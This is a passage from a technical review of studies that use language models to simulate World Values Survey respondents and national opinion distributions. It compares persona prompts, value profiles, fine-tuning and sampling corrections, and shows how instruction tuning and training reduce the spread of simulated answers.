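Xu and colleagues also gave Llama the wrong person's answers, a check any developer could copy. It scored 60.4 percent, only 1.8 points less than with the right person's answers, whereas removing the profile lowered the score by eight or nine points. Most of the benefit of putting answers in the prompt therefore came from showing Llama how people in these countries tend to answer. Even the 1.8 points are uncertain, because a breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives a net loss of 3.5 points for what appears to be the same comparison. The gains GPT-4o made from its 200 statements might also shrink under this check.

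The numbers in the steering vectors can be partly interpreted. The vectors differed most along a line from religious, traditional and anti-immigration views to the opposite views. The steered model's answers placed new respondents along this line in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.73 between their predicted and real positions. But all of the WVS respondents were American or British, and a network trained on them may not have learned the differences that matter in Jordan or Vietnam.

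Other profiles use numbers with names. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. The ratings give scores for 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers average the ratings for each value and then adjust for the respondent's own overall average:

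score for a value = average rating for that value − average across all values

If someone rates tradition 5.0 and averages 4.2 across all the values, subtracting the average gives them a tradition score of 0.8. Someone who also rates tradition 5.0 but averages 5.0 scores 0, because they don't rate tradition above their other values overall. Subtracting the average partly corrects for a habit of giving high ratings, which is harder to correct for in a list of WVS statements.

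However, 19 general values leave out most particular opinions. You can't tell from a high score for tradition what a person thinks of army rule, and two people with the same scores may disagree about it. The developer also has to get people to fill in the questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used answers from 959 Americans, whereas the WVS already has data for dozens of countries.

### How many answers, and which ones

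Profiles taken from the WVS file already include every answer, but a developer who wants to build a profile of an actual user has to ask questions, and people get tired of long questionnaires. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a method that chooses questions one at a time. After each answer, it estimates how much every remaining question would reveal about the answers it has to predict, and asks the most informative one. It stops when even the best remaining question would reveal much less than the first one did.

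On average, it stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions and kept about 94 percent of the gain from using all of a person's answers. A single question provided 44 percent of the gain, and two provided 70 percent. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, kept at most 42 percent. One scale is probably too few for values, because religiosity, for example, is a poor predictor of trust in the police.

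The 94 percent is a share of a small gain. The method's lead of 51 percentage points over the standard test amounted to 1.65 points of accuracy, so the full gain must have been only about 3 points. A language model that made better use of a profile might benefit from many more than eight answers. In the IndieValueCatalog test, GPT-4o was still improving as the number of statements rose from 50 to 200.

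Adding statements to a profile can also make a model less accurate. In EVALUESTEER, the test by Ghate and colleagues described earlier, models were much better at choosing the reply a user would prefer when given only the relevant preferences than when given a full profile of about 200 statements. The full profile included those preferences, but the models often failed to pick them out.

In one conversation about religious belief, the user did not consider God important in their life but held traditional views about raising children, according to their profile. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly chose the reply that affirmed faith. When the researchers had it reason in writing first, it picked out the statement about God and chose correctly. Written reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when it was given value statements, but did not help two of the other three models that could reason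 in writing. These are small or older models, and newer ones may be better at searching a long profile.

Style preferences can also override the values in a profile. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the six models mostly chose style, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. Ghate and colleagues suspected that the 200 statements about values might be weakening one another's effect. They repeated the test with four statements about values and four about style, but the models still favoured style. A developer who includes preferences about tone or length should therefore tell the model explicitly that values come first.

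Poole and Jahanbakhsh select the relevant values automatically for each request. A language model rates every value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies this by the user's score for the value:

priority = user's score × relevance to the request

The prompt includes the two values with the highest priority, along with up to two relevant values that matter little to the user. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a family business for a better-paid job. Tradition and achievement are both fully relevant, and the user scores 0.8 on tradition and −0.5 on achievement. The prompt would tell the model to favour tradition and give achievement less weight. It would leave out the user's views on nature, even if they were stronger, because they aren't relevant to the question.

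To test this, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write advice for 152 people with very different values. Another model then rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value. The researchers calculated the correlation between the ranking of those ratings and each person's ranking of the values, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Information in the prompt | Match with the user's priorities |
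|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Demographics | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
| Only the selected values | 0.372 |

Selecting values worked better than supplying all 19. Combining the selection with small trained add-ons, one for each value, raised the match to 0.522. However, an automatic judge rated the reasoning in those replies 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the plain model. The method worked least well for people who care most about power, status and achievement, perhaps because models learn to give considerate and cautious advice by default.

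These results come mainly from a language model's ratings, and people noticed a smaller change. When 51 readers rated replies on a scale from 1 to 6, the selected values came across only 0.19 points more strongly than in the plain model's replies. The test also measures whether a reply reflects the user's values, not whether the user would find it helpful or agree with it.

Jiang and colleagues found that more statements helped, while the other two teams found that fewer were better. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In EVALUESTEER, the profile already contains the user's view on the subject, so all the other statements are distractions. In IndieValueCatalog, the researchers had removed that view, and the model had to infer it from the person's other statements. A developer could therefore store all of a person's answers, give the model only those relevant to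 the request, and use a broad selection when none are.

Selecting only the relevant answers is risky because relevance varies between people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the same relevance ratings for every user, although a question about a child's school may involve religion for one parent and not for another. But including every answer can also produce strange results. Xu and colleagues had Llama play people whose general beliefs about the world were in the prompt and write opinions on subjects such as medicine. Llama recited those beliefs in 78 percent of its texts, compared with about 1 percent for the version that received them as numbers.

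### Whether to add demographic details

The WVS already includes demographic details, and IndieValueCatalog turns 31 of them into statements such as "I'm an immigrant to this country". Adding these to a person's value statements barely improved GPT-4o's predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. It did help GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the smaller model is worse at interpreting the value statements.

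Demographics help more on topics the profile doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the simulated people's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 54.8 percent on those topics, but only from 90.78 to 90.54 percent on questions the profile covered. The larger drop roughly halved the interpreted profiles' lead over plain statements, so demographics may account for some of the apparent benefit of interpretation.

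The details a developer includes also matter. In most of the datasets that Sorensen and colleagues tested, demographics added little. The exception was American opinion surveys, where demographics predicted answers better than written descriptions did, largely because they included party affiliation, which is closer to a stated value than to a fact like age. Using demographics and a description together generally worked best.

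Value statements reveal some demographic details but not others. Wang and colleagues gave a model only the passages about a person's values and asked it to guess the demographic details. It identified the country of every German but only 45 percent of Canadians, and the education level of fewer than 8 percent of Indians. Leaving out education therefore removes information that the model can't recover from the values. Leaving out the country removes less in places like Germany, but including it still helps a model judge what an answer of 5 out of 10 means there.

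A model may rely on what is typical of a respondent's group and ignore the respondent's own answers. For example, an Egyptian who says that religion is not important in their life is unusual, and if the profile also names the country, the model may give answers more typical of Egyptians. Developers can check for this by changing only the country in a profile and asking about subjects that the person's statements already settle. If the model's answers change, the country is overriding what the person said.

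## Simulating a population from profiles and by fine-tuning

Developers who simulate a country's population need the right average answer and the right amount of disagreement. Suppose half of a country's people rate the acceptability of divorce 3 out of 10 and the other half rate it 7. If half of the simulated people answer 4 and the other half answer 6, the average is 5 in both cases, but the simulated people disagree much less than the real ones.

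The spread ratio measures this difference:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the simulated answers / standard deviation of the human answers

The standard deviations here are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 0.5. It would be 0 if every simulated person answered 5, and above 1 if the simulated people disagreed more than the real ones. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the simulated answers match the real ones. If half of the simulated people answered 1 and half answered 5, the ratio would be 1 but the average would be two points too low.

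Simulated people can give different answers because they have different profiles, or because the model assigns a probability to each option and then randomly draws one. Many researchers instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer. Everyone with the same profile then gives the same answer, so the setting itself removes part of the disagreement.

### Prompting with ten answers from a real person

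Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, build a simulated population from real respondents. To simulate Jordan, for example, they draw people at random from the Jordanian data and take each person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They replace each answer with a sentence beginning with "You", which a language model wrote in advance, and the ten sentences form a persona. They then give the model under test the persona, an instruction to answer as that person, and a question that is not among the ten. They record the probability it gives to each option and average these probabilities over all the personas to get a national answer distribution.

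The sentences need careful wording, because if a persona includes opposition to homosexuality, a model may answer as if the person were conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore had a language model write sentences that hedge against such generalizations, and these gave more accurate results than unhedged ones. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the hedged sentences.

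The researchers tested twelve models on 35 questions in ten countries and territories. Nine were from the outer edge of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan), and the tenth was the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas estimated the national average more accurately than prompts that told the model to answer as a typical human, a typical person from the country, or someone with certain demographic details. The gains were largest for countries that models tend to know less well, such as Ghana.

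The descriptions also did substantially better than the respondents' raw answers to the same questions. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models without special training predict better from an interpretation of someone's answers than from the answers themselves. Adding the country's name greatly improved the results with raw answers and demographic personas but only slightly improved those with value personas, so the ten descriptions seem to include much of what a model would otherwise infer from the name. A developer may not need many personas, because the error fell quickly as the first few were added and then levelled off.

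Some test questions closely resemble the ten in the persona. Someone's views on abortion and homosexuality predict their view of divorce well, and a person who signs petitions is more likely to join a boycott. But the value personas beat the country prompts on most questions, so these easy cases can't explain the whole improvement. The comparison also leaves out statistical methods that predict an answer from the same ten answers. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, such methods did better than an untrained language model.

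Each of the ten questions improved the predictions on average, but not everywhere. Including post-materialism made them much better for Japan and Sweden but worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A developer who shortens the persona based on results from one country could therefore remove a question that matters in another.

### Widening the answers without moving the average

The value personas produced more disagreement than the country prompts, but still far less than the surveys show. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities so that it picks unlikely options more often. On an ordered scale, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for the shift with a second step:

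new probability of option k ∝ (old probability of k)^(1/T) × e^(β × k)

T is the temperature, and values above 1 spread the answers out. The second factor tilts the distribution towards one end of the scale, and a computer searches for the β that restores the original average. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a model gives the answers to a four-point question, numbered 1 to 4, probabilities of 1, 81, 9 and 9 percent, so that the average answer is 2.26. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, giving 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, or about 6, 56, 19 and 19 percent after rescaling. This raises the average to 2.50, the middle of the scale. Multiplying each new probability by e^(βk), where k is the answer's number, and rescaling again returns the average to 2.26 when β is about −0.35.

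| Answer | Original | Temperature of 2 | Temperature of 2, average restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 19% | 11% |
| Average | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.26 |
| Standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

If people's real answers had a standard deviation of 0.78, the correction would raise the spread ratio from 0.80 to 1. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to the human answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones, and the national averages stayed as accurate as before.

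The correction fixes the amount of disagreement but doesn't show who disagrees. It makes every persona's answer less certain, so a devout Jordanian persona becomes more likely to give an irreligious answer, whether or not any real devout Jordanians would. This does no harm in a chart of national percentages, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know how religious and non-religious people differ.

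### Training on national percentages

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, instead trained models to predict how a country's answers divide. Their prompt asks, for example, how someone from Andorra would answer a question about interest in politics, and lists four options labelled A to D. The real shares are about 15, 29, 28 and 28 percent. The model assigns a probability to each letter as the first word of its reply, and training adjusts the model to bring those probabilities closer to the shares:

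loss = sum over options of human share × log(human share / model's probability)

The loss is zero only when the two distributions match, so a model that predicts the most common answer for everyone in Andorra does badly. In the Singapore study, by contrast, Tan and colleagues trained models on each group's most common answer and left out the minority's views.

Cao and colleagues trained on 150 questions in 46 countries and territories. They held back eight African countries, a set of middle-income countries, and all the questions on political participation and political systems. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. For the third column, they replaced the country in the prompt with a different one chosen at random.

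| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Middle-income countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
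| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Training raised the average score by 0.210, and most of that gain (0.173) remained when the prompt named the wrong country. So the model had mainly learned how people anywhere tend to answer survey questions. Naming the right country raised the score more on the training questions than on new ones, so what the model learned about national differences carried over only partly to new topics.

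The chat model's score before survey training was also unusually low. The base version of the same model, which Meta had not yet tuned to follow instructions, averaged 0.765 without survey training. On new questions, the trained chat model scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the untrained base model, so much of its improvement on those questions may have come from undoing an effect of instruction tuning.

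Cao and colleagues also used the average answers of the training countries as a baseline, which scored only about 0.51 on the training questions. This is surprisingly low, because the trained model scored about 0.83 on the same questions with the wrong country in the prompt. The average across countries should be at least a reasonable guess for any one country, as it was in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so it would be worth recalculating this baseline before relying on the comparison.

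The training transferred to a different survey. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, the model's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the middle-income countries. The share of questions on which it identified the most common answer rose from 47 to 56 percent for the first group and from 45 to 57 percent for the second. But with or without this training, the models predicted answers that differed less between countries than the real answers do.

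### Training a separate model for each culture

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether learning a country's survey answers changes how a model behaves on other tasks. They trained a separate add-on for each of ten cultures, such as Korean, Turkish and Arabic, on answers from the WVS. They then had the model judge, with each add-on in turn, whether texts from each culture were offensive. If the Korean add-on had learned something specific to Korea, it should have judged Korean texts better than the other nine did.

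Adilazuarda and colleagues measure distinctiveness by dividing the score of a culture's own add-on by the best score any add-on reached on that culture's texts. They then average the results over the ten cultures. If the Korean add-on scores 36 on Korean texts and the best add-on, the Greek one, scores 40, Korea's result is 0.9. With WVS training alone, the average for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.76, so other cultures' add-ons often did considerably better than the culture's own. They conclude that training on survey data alone can make cultures more alike in the models.

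The measure does not quite support that conclusion, because ten identical models would tie on every text and get a perfect score of 1. A score of 0.76 means that the add-ons differ, but not in ways that match the cultures they represent. It is also unclear why training on survey answers about how much Koreans value family or trust their government should help a model detect an insult in Korean. The result is stronger evidence that survey answers transfer poorly to this task than that training on them erases differences in values.

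The researchers then added Wikipedia articles about each culture, along with NormAd, a collection of short scenarios about social norms, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

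Only the combination of the WVS and NormAd raised distinctiveness for all three models. Using all three sources lowered it for two models and left it unchanged for the third. The scenarios also raised Llama's score for detecting offensive texts from 29.6 to 40.9 out of 100, but barely changed the results of the other two models. Scenarios may help because they show what a value looks like in a particular situation, which a rating from 1 to 4 does not.

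Training on the WVS also changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics. The chat version of Llama scored 45.4 before training and 42.8 on average afterwards. The base version scored 35.1 before training, and afterwards its scores ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish add-on to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Training on Turkish opinions about family and religion is unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of biology, so the add-ons probably changed how well it followed the test's instructions. The results of training on NormAd alone also suggest this, since Gemma's score fell to 8.1, well below the 25 or so expected from guessing. A developer should still repeat a general test after survey training, because a model that no longer answers in the right format is hard to use even if it has kept its knowledge.

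### How accuracy rose while disagreement fell

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the spread ratio directly, using 10,000 respondent-question pairs from twelve countries. Each respondent is described in a persona of about 60 words, which gives their age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and involvement in community life. It also places them at one of three levels on each axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A model uses the persona to predict the respondent's answer to one of six questions, which cover the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, whether homosexuality can be justified, and whether wife-beating can be justified.

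Ziaei compared eleven models without survey training, including successive versions of one model. The first version was the base model Llama 3.1 70B, which only continues text. The Allen Institute for AI turned it into a chat model, Tulu 3, first by instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, and then in two further stages. Ziaei also trained models on WVS answers to 15 other questions. Some of this training used the answers as plain examples. The rest included DPO, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. The preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected answer came from another respondent.

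| Model or rule | Correct answers | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3, trained on WVS answers with DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on WVS answers as examples | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on WVS answers with DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 |
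| Each question's most common answer | 52.6% | 0 |
| Each question's most common answer in the country | 63.2% | 0 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The base model's answers had been too varied, so some of the lost spread was probably noise, but the tuned model's spread was further from 1 than the base model's. Training on the WVS then raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points but reduced the spread further. It still brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. The average Wasserstein-1 distance, which also reflects errors in the average answer, fell from 0.69 to 0.55 points on the answer scale. The base model had the lowest distance, 0.52.

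The last two rows show the accuracy of two simple rules for comparison. Giving everyone in the world the most common answer to each question was right 52.6 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (52.8 percent). Giving everyone their country's most common answer did better than every model, though its accuracy is slightly inflated because the same data were used to find those answers and to test them. Scoring by exact matches therefore rewards a model for ignoring the persona and giving the majority's answer.

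The loss of spread was much greater in some countries than in others. The table shows results for the version of Tulu 3 trained on the WVS.

| Country | Correct answers | Spread ratio | Spread the persona can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
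| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model looks more accurate for Nigeria than for Great Britain, although it gave nearly identical answers for the 660 Nigerians. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that it simulates Nigerians better.

For the last column, Ziaei grouped WVS respondents whose personas were the same apart from their exact age and calculated how much the groups' average answers differ. Suppose religious people in a country rate divorce 3 on average and others rate it 7, the two groups are equally large, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. The total variance is then 8, with 4 between the groups and 4 within them. A model that gave everyone their group's average would have a spread ratio of √(4/8), or 0.71, even though it was right about both groups. Ziaei's personas explain less of the variance than in this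 example, and the corresponding ratio averages 0.31 over the twelve countries.

Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria fall below this level, so the model failed to use differences that the personas describe. The high British figure is not clearly a success either. With greedy decoding, all of the spread comes from differences between personas, so a ratio of 0.87 means the model made those differences more than twice as large as they really are. For example, a more traditional Briton and a more secular one disagree far more in the simulation than in the survey.

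The difference between countries appeared during instruction tuning. The base model had a ratio of 1.21 in the five Western countries and 1.22 in the other seven. These ratios fell to 0.81 and 0.43 after instruction tuning, and to 0.76 and 0.33 after training on the WVS. Ziaei suggests that models have seen less text from the non-Western countries but did not measure this. The Qwen models showed little or no difference between the two groups, so survey training doesn't always produce one.

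The loss matters more for some questions than for others. Nearly everyone calls family very important, so a simulation in which everyone does is almost right. On wife-beating, Tulu 3 answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents after WVS training, and so did GPT-4o. That is the most common answer worldwide, but Kenyans gave an average of 3.44 out of 10. An organisation that used the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence would miss the people who think wife-beating can be justified.

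### The same loss in smaller models

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar pattern in six models with four to nine billion parameters. They trained the models on answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries and tested them on other respondents, using personas made of demographic details. They also measured diversity, the average difference between the answers of two people from different countries, on a scale where 100 means that the answers always differ as much as possible.

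Training improved the match with individual respondents by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 among real people. On average, the trained models used fewer than two of the available options per question across all their personas. These were not always the most common answers among real respondents. For example, 54 percent of real respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" for every persona. That answer is next to several others, so it is rarely far from the respondent's real answer.

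Zhang and colleagues warn that training can leave minorities worse off, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched least well. The evidence is mixed, since training on all 14 countries made the match for this group worse in three models and better in the other three. Training without the United States and Australia made it worse in all six.

### Attempts to bring the disagreement back

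Because greedy decoding removes some disagreement, Ziaei repeated the test at a temperature of 1, so that the models sampled answers from their own probabilities. Only 3.7 percent of the answers from the WVS-trained Tulu 3 changed, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model trained with DPO, 7.1 percent changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. These models evidently put almost all their probability on one answer, so sampling restores little disagreement. Ziaei did not try temperatures above 1 or a correction like that of Abels and colleagues.

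Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did not help either. When Ziaei rewarded Qwen mainly for matching the respondent exactly, the model hardly changed. Another version rewarded each answer according to how common it was in the respondent's country, to try to teach the model the full distribution of answers. The spread ratio fell to 0.21, because the best way to earn that reward is to give the most common answer every time. A reward for matching the proportions of answers might have worked better.

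Ziaei restored part of the spread by taking 5 percent of the answers from the original Qwen 3.5 9B and the rest from the WVS-trained Tulu 3. On the data held back for this test, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3 to 57.0 percent. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The Qwen model, which Ziaei calls unaligned, is instruction-tuned but has had no WVS training.

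Some of this recovery may be noise, because a few extreme answers can raise the standard deviation a lot. On the question about wife-beating, Nigerians' real answers average 2.23, with a standard deviation of 1.99. If 95 percent of simulated Nigerians answered 1 and the other 5 percent answered 10, the standard deviation would be 1.96. The spread ratio would be almost perfect, even though the real answers are distributed very differently. But mixing in the second model also lowered the Wasserstein-1 distance from 0.54 to 0.51, so it brought a small real improvement.

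Finally, Ziaei tried different prompts on GPT-4o. Telling it to answer as one randomly chosen person who fits the profile, instead of giving the most typical answer, raised the spread ratio only from 0.61 to 0.68. Asking it to write a percentage for each option and then drawing an answer from those percentages raised the ratio too far, to 1.34, and lowered accuracy from 51.2 to 39.5 percent. With this method, the simulated people disagreed about the importance of family twice as much as real people do. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the percentages a model writes are often flatter than the distribution of people's real answers.

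### When accuracy and disagreement conflict

Part of the conflict between predicting individuals and matching the group's distribution is arithmetic. Suppose 60 percent of the people with a certain profile answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no. A model that always predicts yes is right 60 percent of the time, but its answers have no spread. A model that predicts yes for a random 60 percent of them reproduces the group's distribution exactly, but it matches a given person only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A more informative profile makes this loss of accuracy smaller. If 95 percent of people with the same profile gave the same answer, the two accuracies would be 95 and 90.5 percent.

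So a developer has to decide what the simulation is for. If the goal is to guess what one user thinks, the most probable answer is the best choice. Simulating a population requires drawing answers in realistic proportions, which can be expected to produce fewer exact matches than always giving the majority's answer.

The conflict disappears when researchers score a model's probabilities instead of its single answers. Ziaei argues that ordinary training pushes a model towards the average answer for each persona, and these averages necessarily vary less than people's answers do. That is true of methods that minimise squared error, but language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real proportions. In the example, the best-trained model would give yes a probability of 60 percent. Its answers would stop showing the disagreement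 only if someone took the most probable answer every time.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on individual answers to three surveys, including 53 questions from the WVS, and recorded the models' full answer probabilities for each demographic group. They then divided the chance that two of a model's answers for the same group match by the chance that two real people's answers match. A score of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as real people's do. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, two people match half the time, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 2.

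| Model | WVS, untrained | WVS, trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.92 | 1.01 |

The models also moved closer to people's actual answers, so the added variety was not just noise. However, too little training can move a model further from the human level. Qwen 3.5 2B started near that level, but small amounts of WVS data raised its score to as much as 1.39 before larger amounts brought it back. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the human level. The results also held for respondents left out of the training data.

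These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ziaei and of Zhang and colleagues, because the three studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues trained on individual answers but used only greedy decoding, so they would have missed any disagreement in the models' probabilities. Ziaei drew answers at random, but only from models trained with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one person's answer to another's and doesn't require its probabilities to match the proportions in the population. Ziaei did not repeat the temperature test on the Qwen model trained on the answers as plain examples, the method closest to that of Skobelev and colleagues.

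Fine-tuning on survey answers therefore doesn't have to remove disagreement. The safest approach on this evidence is to train on several thousand individual answers or on national percentages, and then sample answers from the model's probabilities. Developers should avoid DPO and check each country separately, because a good average can hide a poor match in one country, such as Nigeria. Simulation methods also differ in how well they reproduce the spread of human answers. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) shows several methods concentrating their predictions on a few options for two WVS questions, on competition and on satisfaction with the political system, while its own method, PARADE, comes closer to the human spread.

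### Whether real profiles avoid the loss

Using real respondents' values in the prompt reduces the loss of disagreement but doesn't prevent it. Ziaei based the personas on real people, but the simulated answers were still far too uniform. Abels and colleagues kept each person's ten answers separate instead of reducing them to three levels on two axes, and used all of the model's probabilities. Their simulated populations were more varied than those from country prompts, but also needed the correction to reach the human level.

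Longer profiles should help because they explain more of the differences between people. The remaining differences have to come from random draws. Like draws from national percentages, these draws weaken the correlations between a person's answers, unless the model is given the answers it has already produced for that person.

A developer who has the microdata may not need a language model to simulate a population. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula did as well as the best simulated respondents. A copula is a statistical method that generates whole sets of answers with chosen percentages and correlations. Like other statistical methods, it works only for questions people have already answered. Language models can also answer new questions, but the models of Cao and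 colleagues did worst on those.

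## Testing models with the same survey questions

The usual way to check whether a simulated Jordan is accurate is to ask the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real people. The same method works for a model without a profile. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides this method into four stages: writing the prompt, running the model, extracting an answer and scoring it. Different choices at these stages have led to inconsistent results.

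Even a careful version of this test has three possible problems. A model's answers may change with the wording of the prompt or from one try to the next. The value profile and the answers used to check it may come from the same survey. The model may also have seen the survey's published results during training.

### Five GPT models on the cultural map

The best-known use of the check is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and told each to answer as "an average human being". They then placed the models on the map with 107 countries and territories and measured how far each model was from each of them.

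All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model that it was born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71 percent of the countries. The table shows its distance from some of the countries.

| Country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
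| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The prompt nearly eliminated the error for Jordan but created a large one for Finland. GPT-4o described Finns better when it answered as an average human being than as a Finn.

Tao and colleagues averaged responses over ten versions of the instruction for every model except GPT-3, to allow for the effect of wording. They found that no particular wording had a systematic effect. But the versions differed only in a few words, such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and larger changes in wording can have larger effects.

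### Answers that change with the wording

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. They wrote the instruction in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten descriptions of the respondent for each, which made 30 prompts. They also ran one of the prompts ten times. For every model and question they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over prompts) / spread between models

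Each spread is a standard deviation, the last one across the models' average answers. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 0.3 over repeats and 0.9 over prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the noise exceeds the signal.

This happened for 49 of the 117 pairs of a model and a question, or 42 percent. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, passed on all ten. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study, so the exact coordinates don't seem reliable. However, all ten models with a position on the map, including the Chinese ones, still landed in its self-expressive half, so the broad Western lean does seem solid.

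The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio shows whether the test can distinguish models from each other, but not whether it can identify which country a model resembles. Suppose all the models rate homosexuality between 9 and 10, their averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the noise is 0.4. The ratio is 1.3 and the question fails. But if national averages run from 2 to 9, the answers still clearly place the models near the top of that range. The ratio also depends on which models are included, because adding one with unusual answers increases the spread and makes the others look more reliable.

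Adding the two kinds of noise is also strict, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation in the first example is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or 0.95, and the question passes. But a low ratio shows only that a model answers consistently, since a model that always answered 5 would have no noise.

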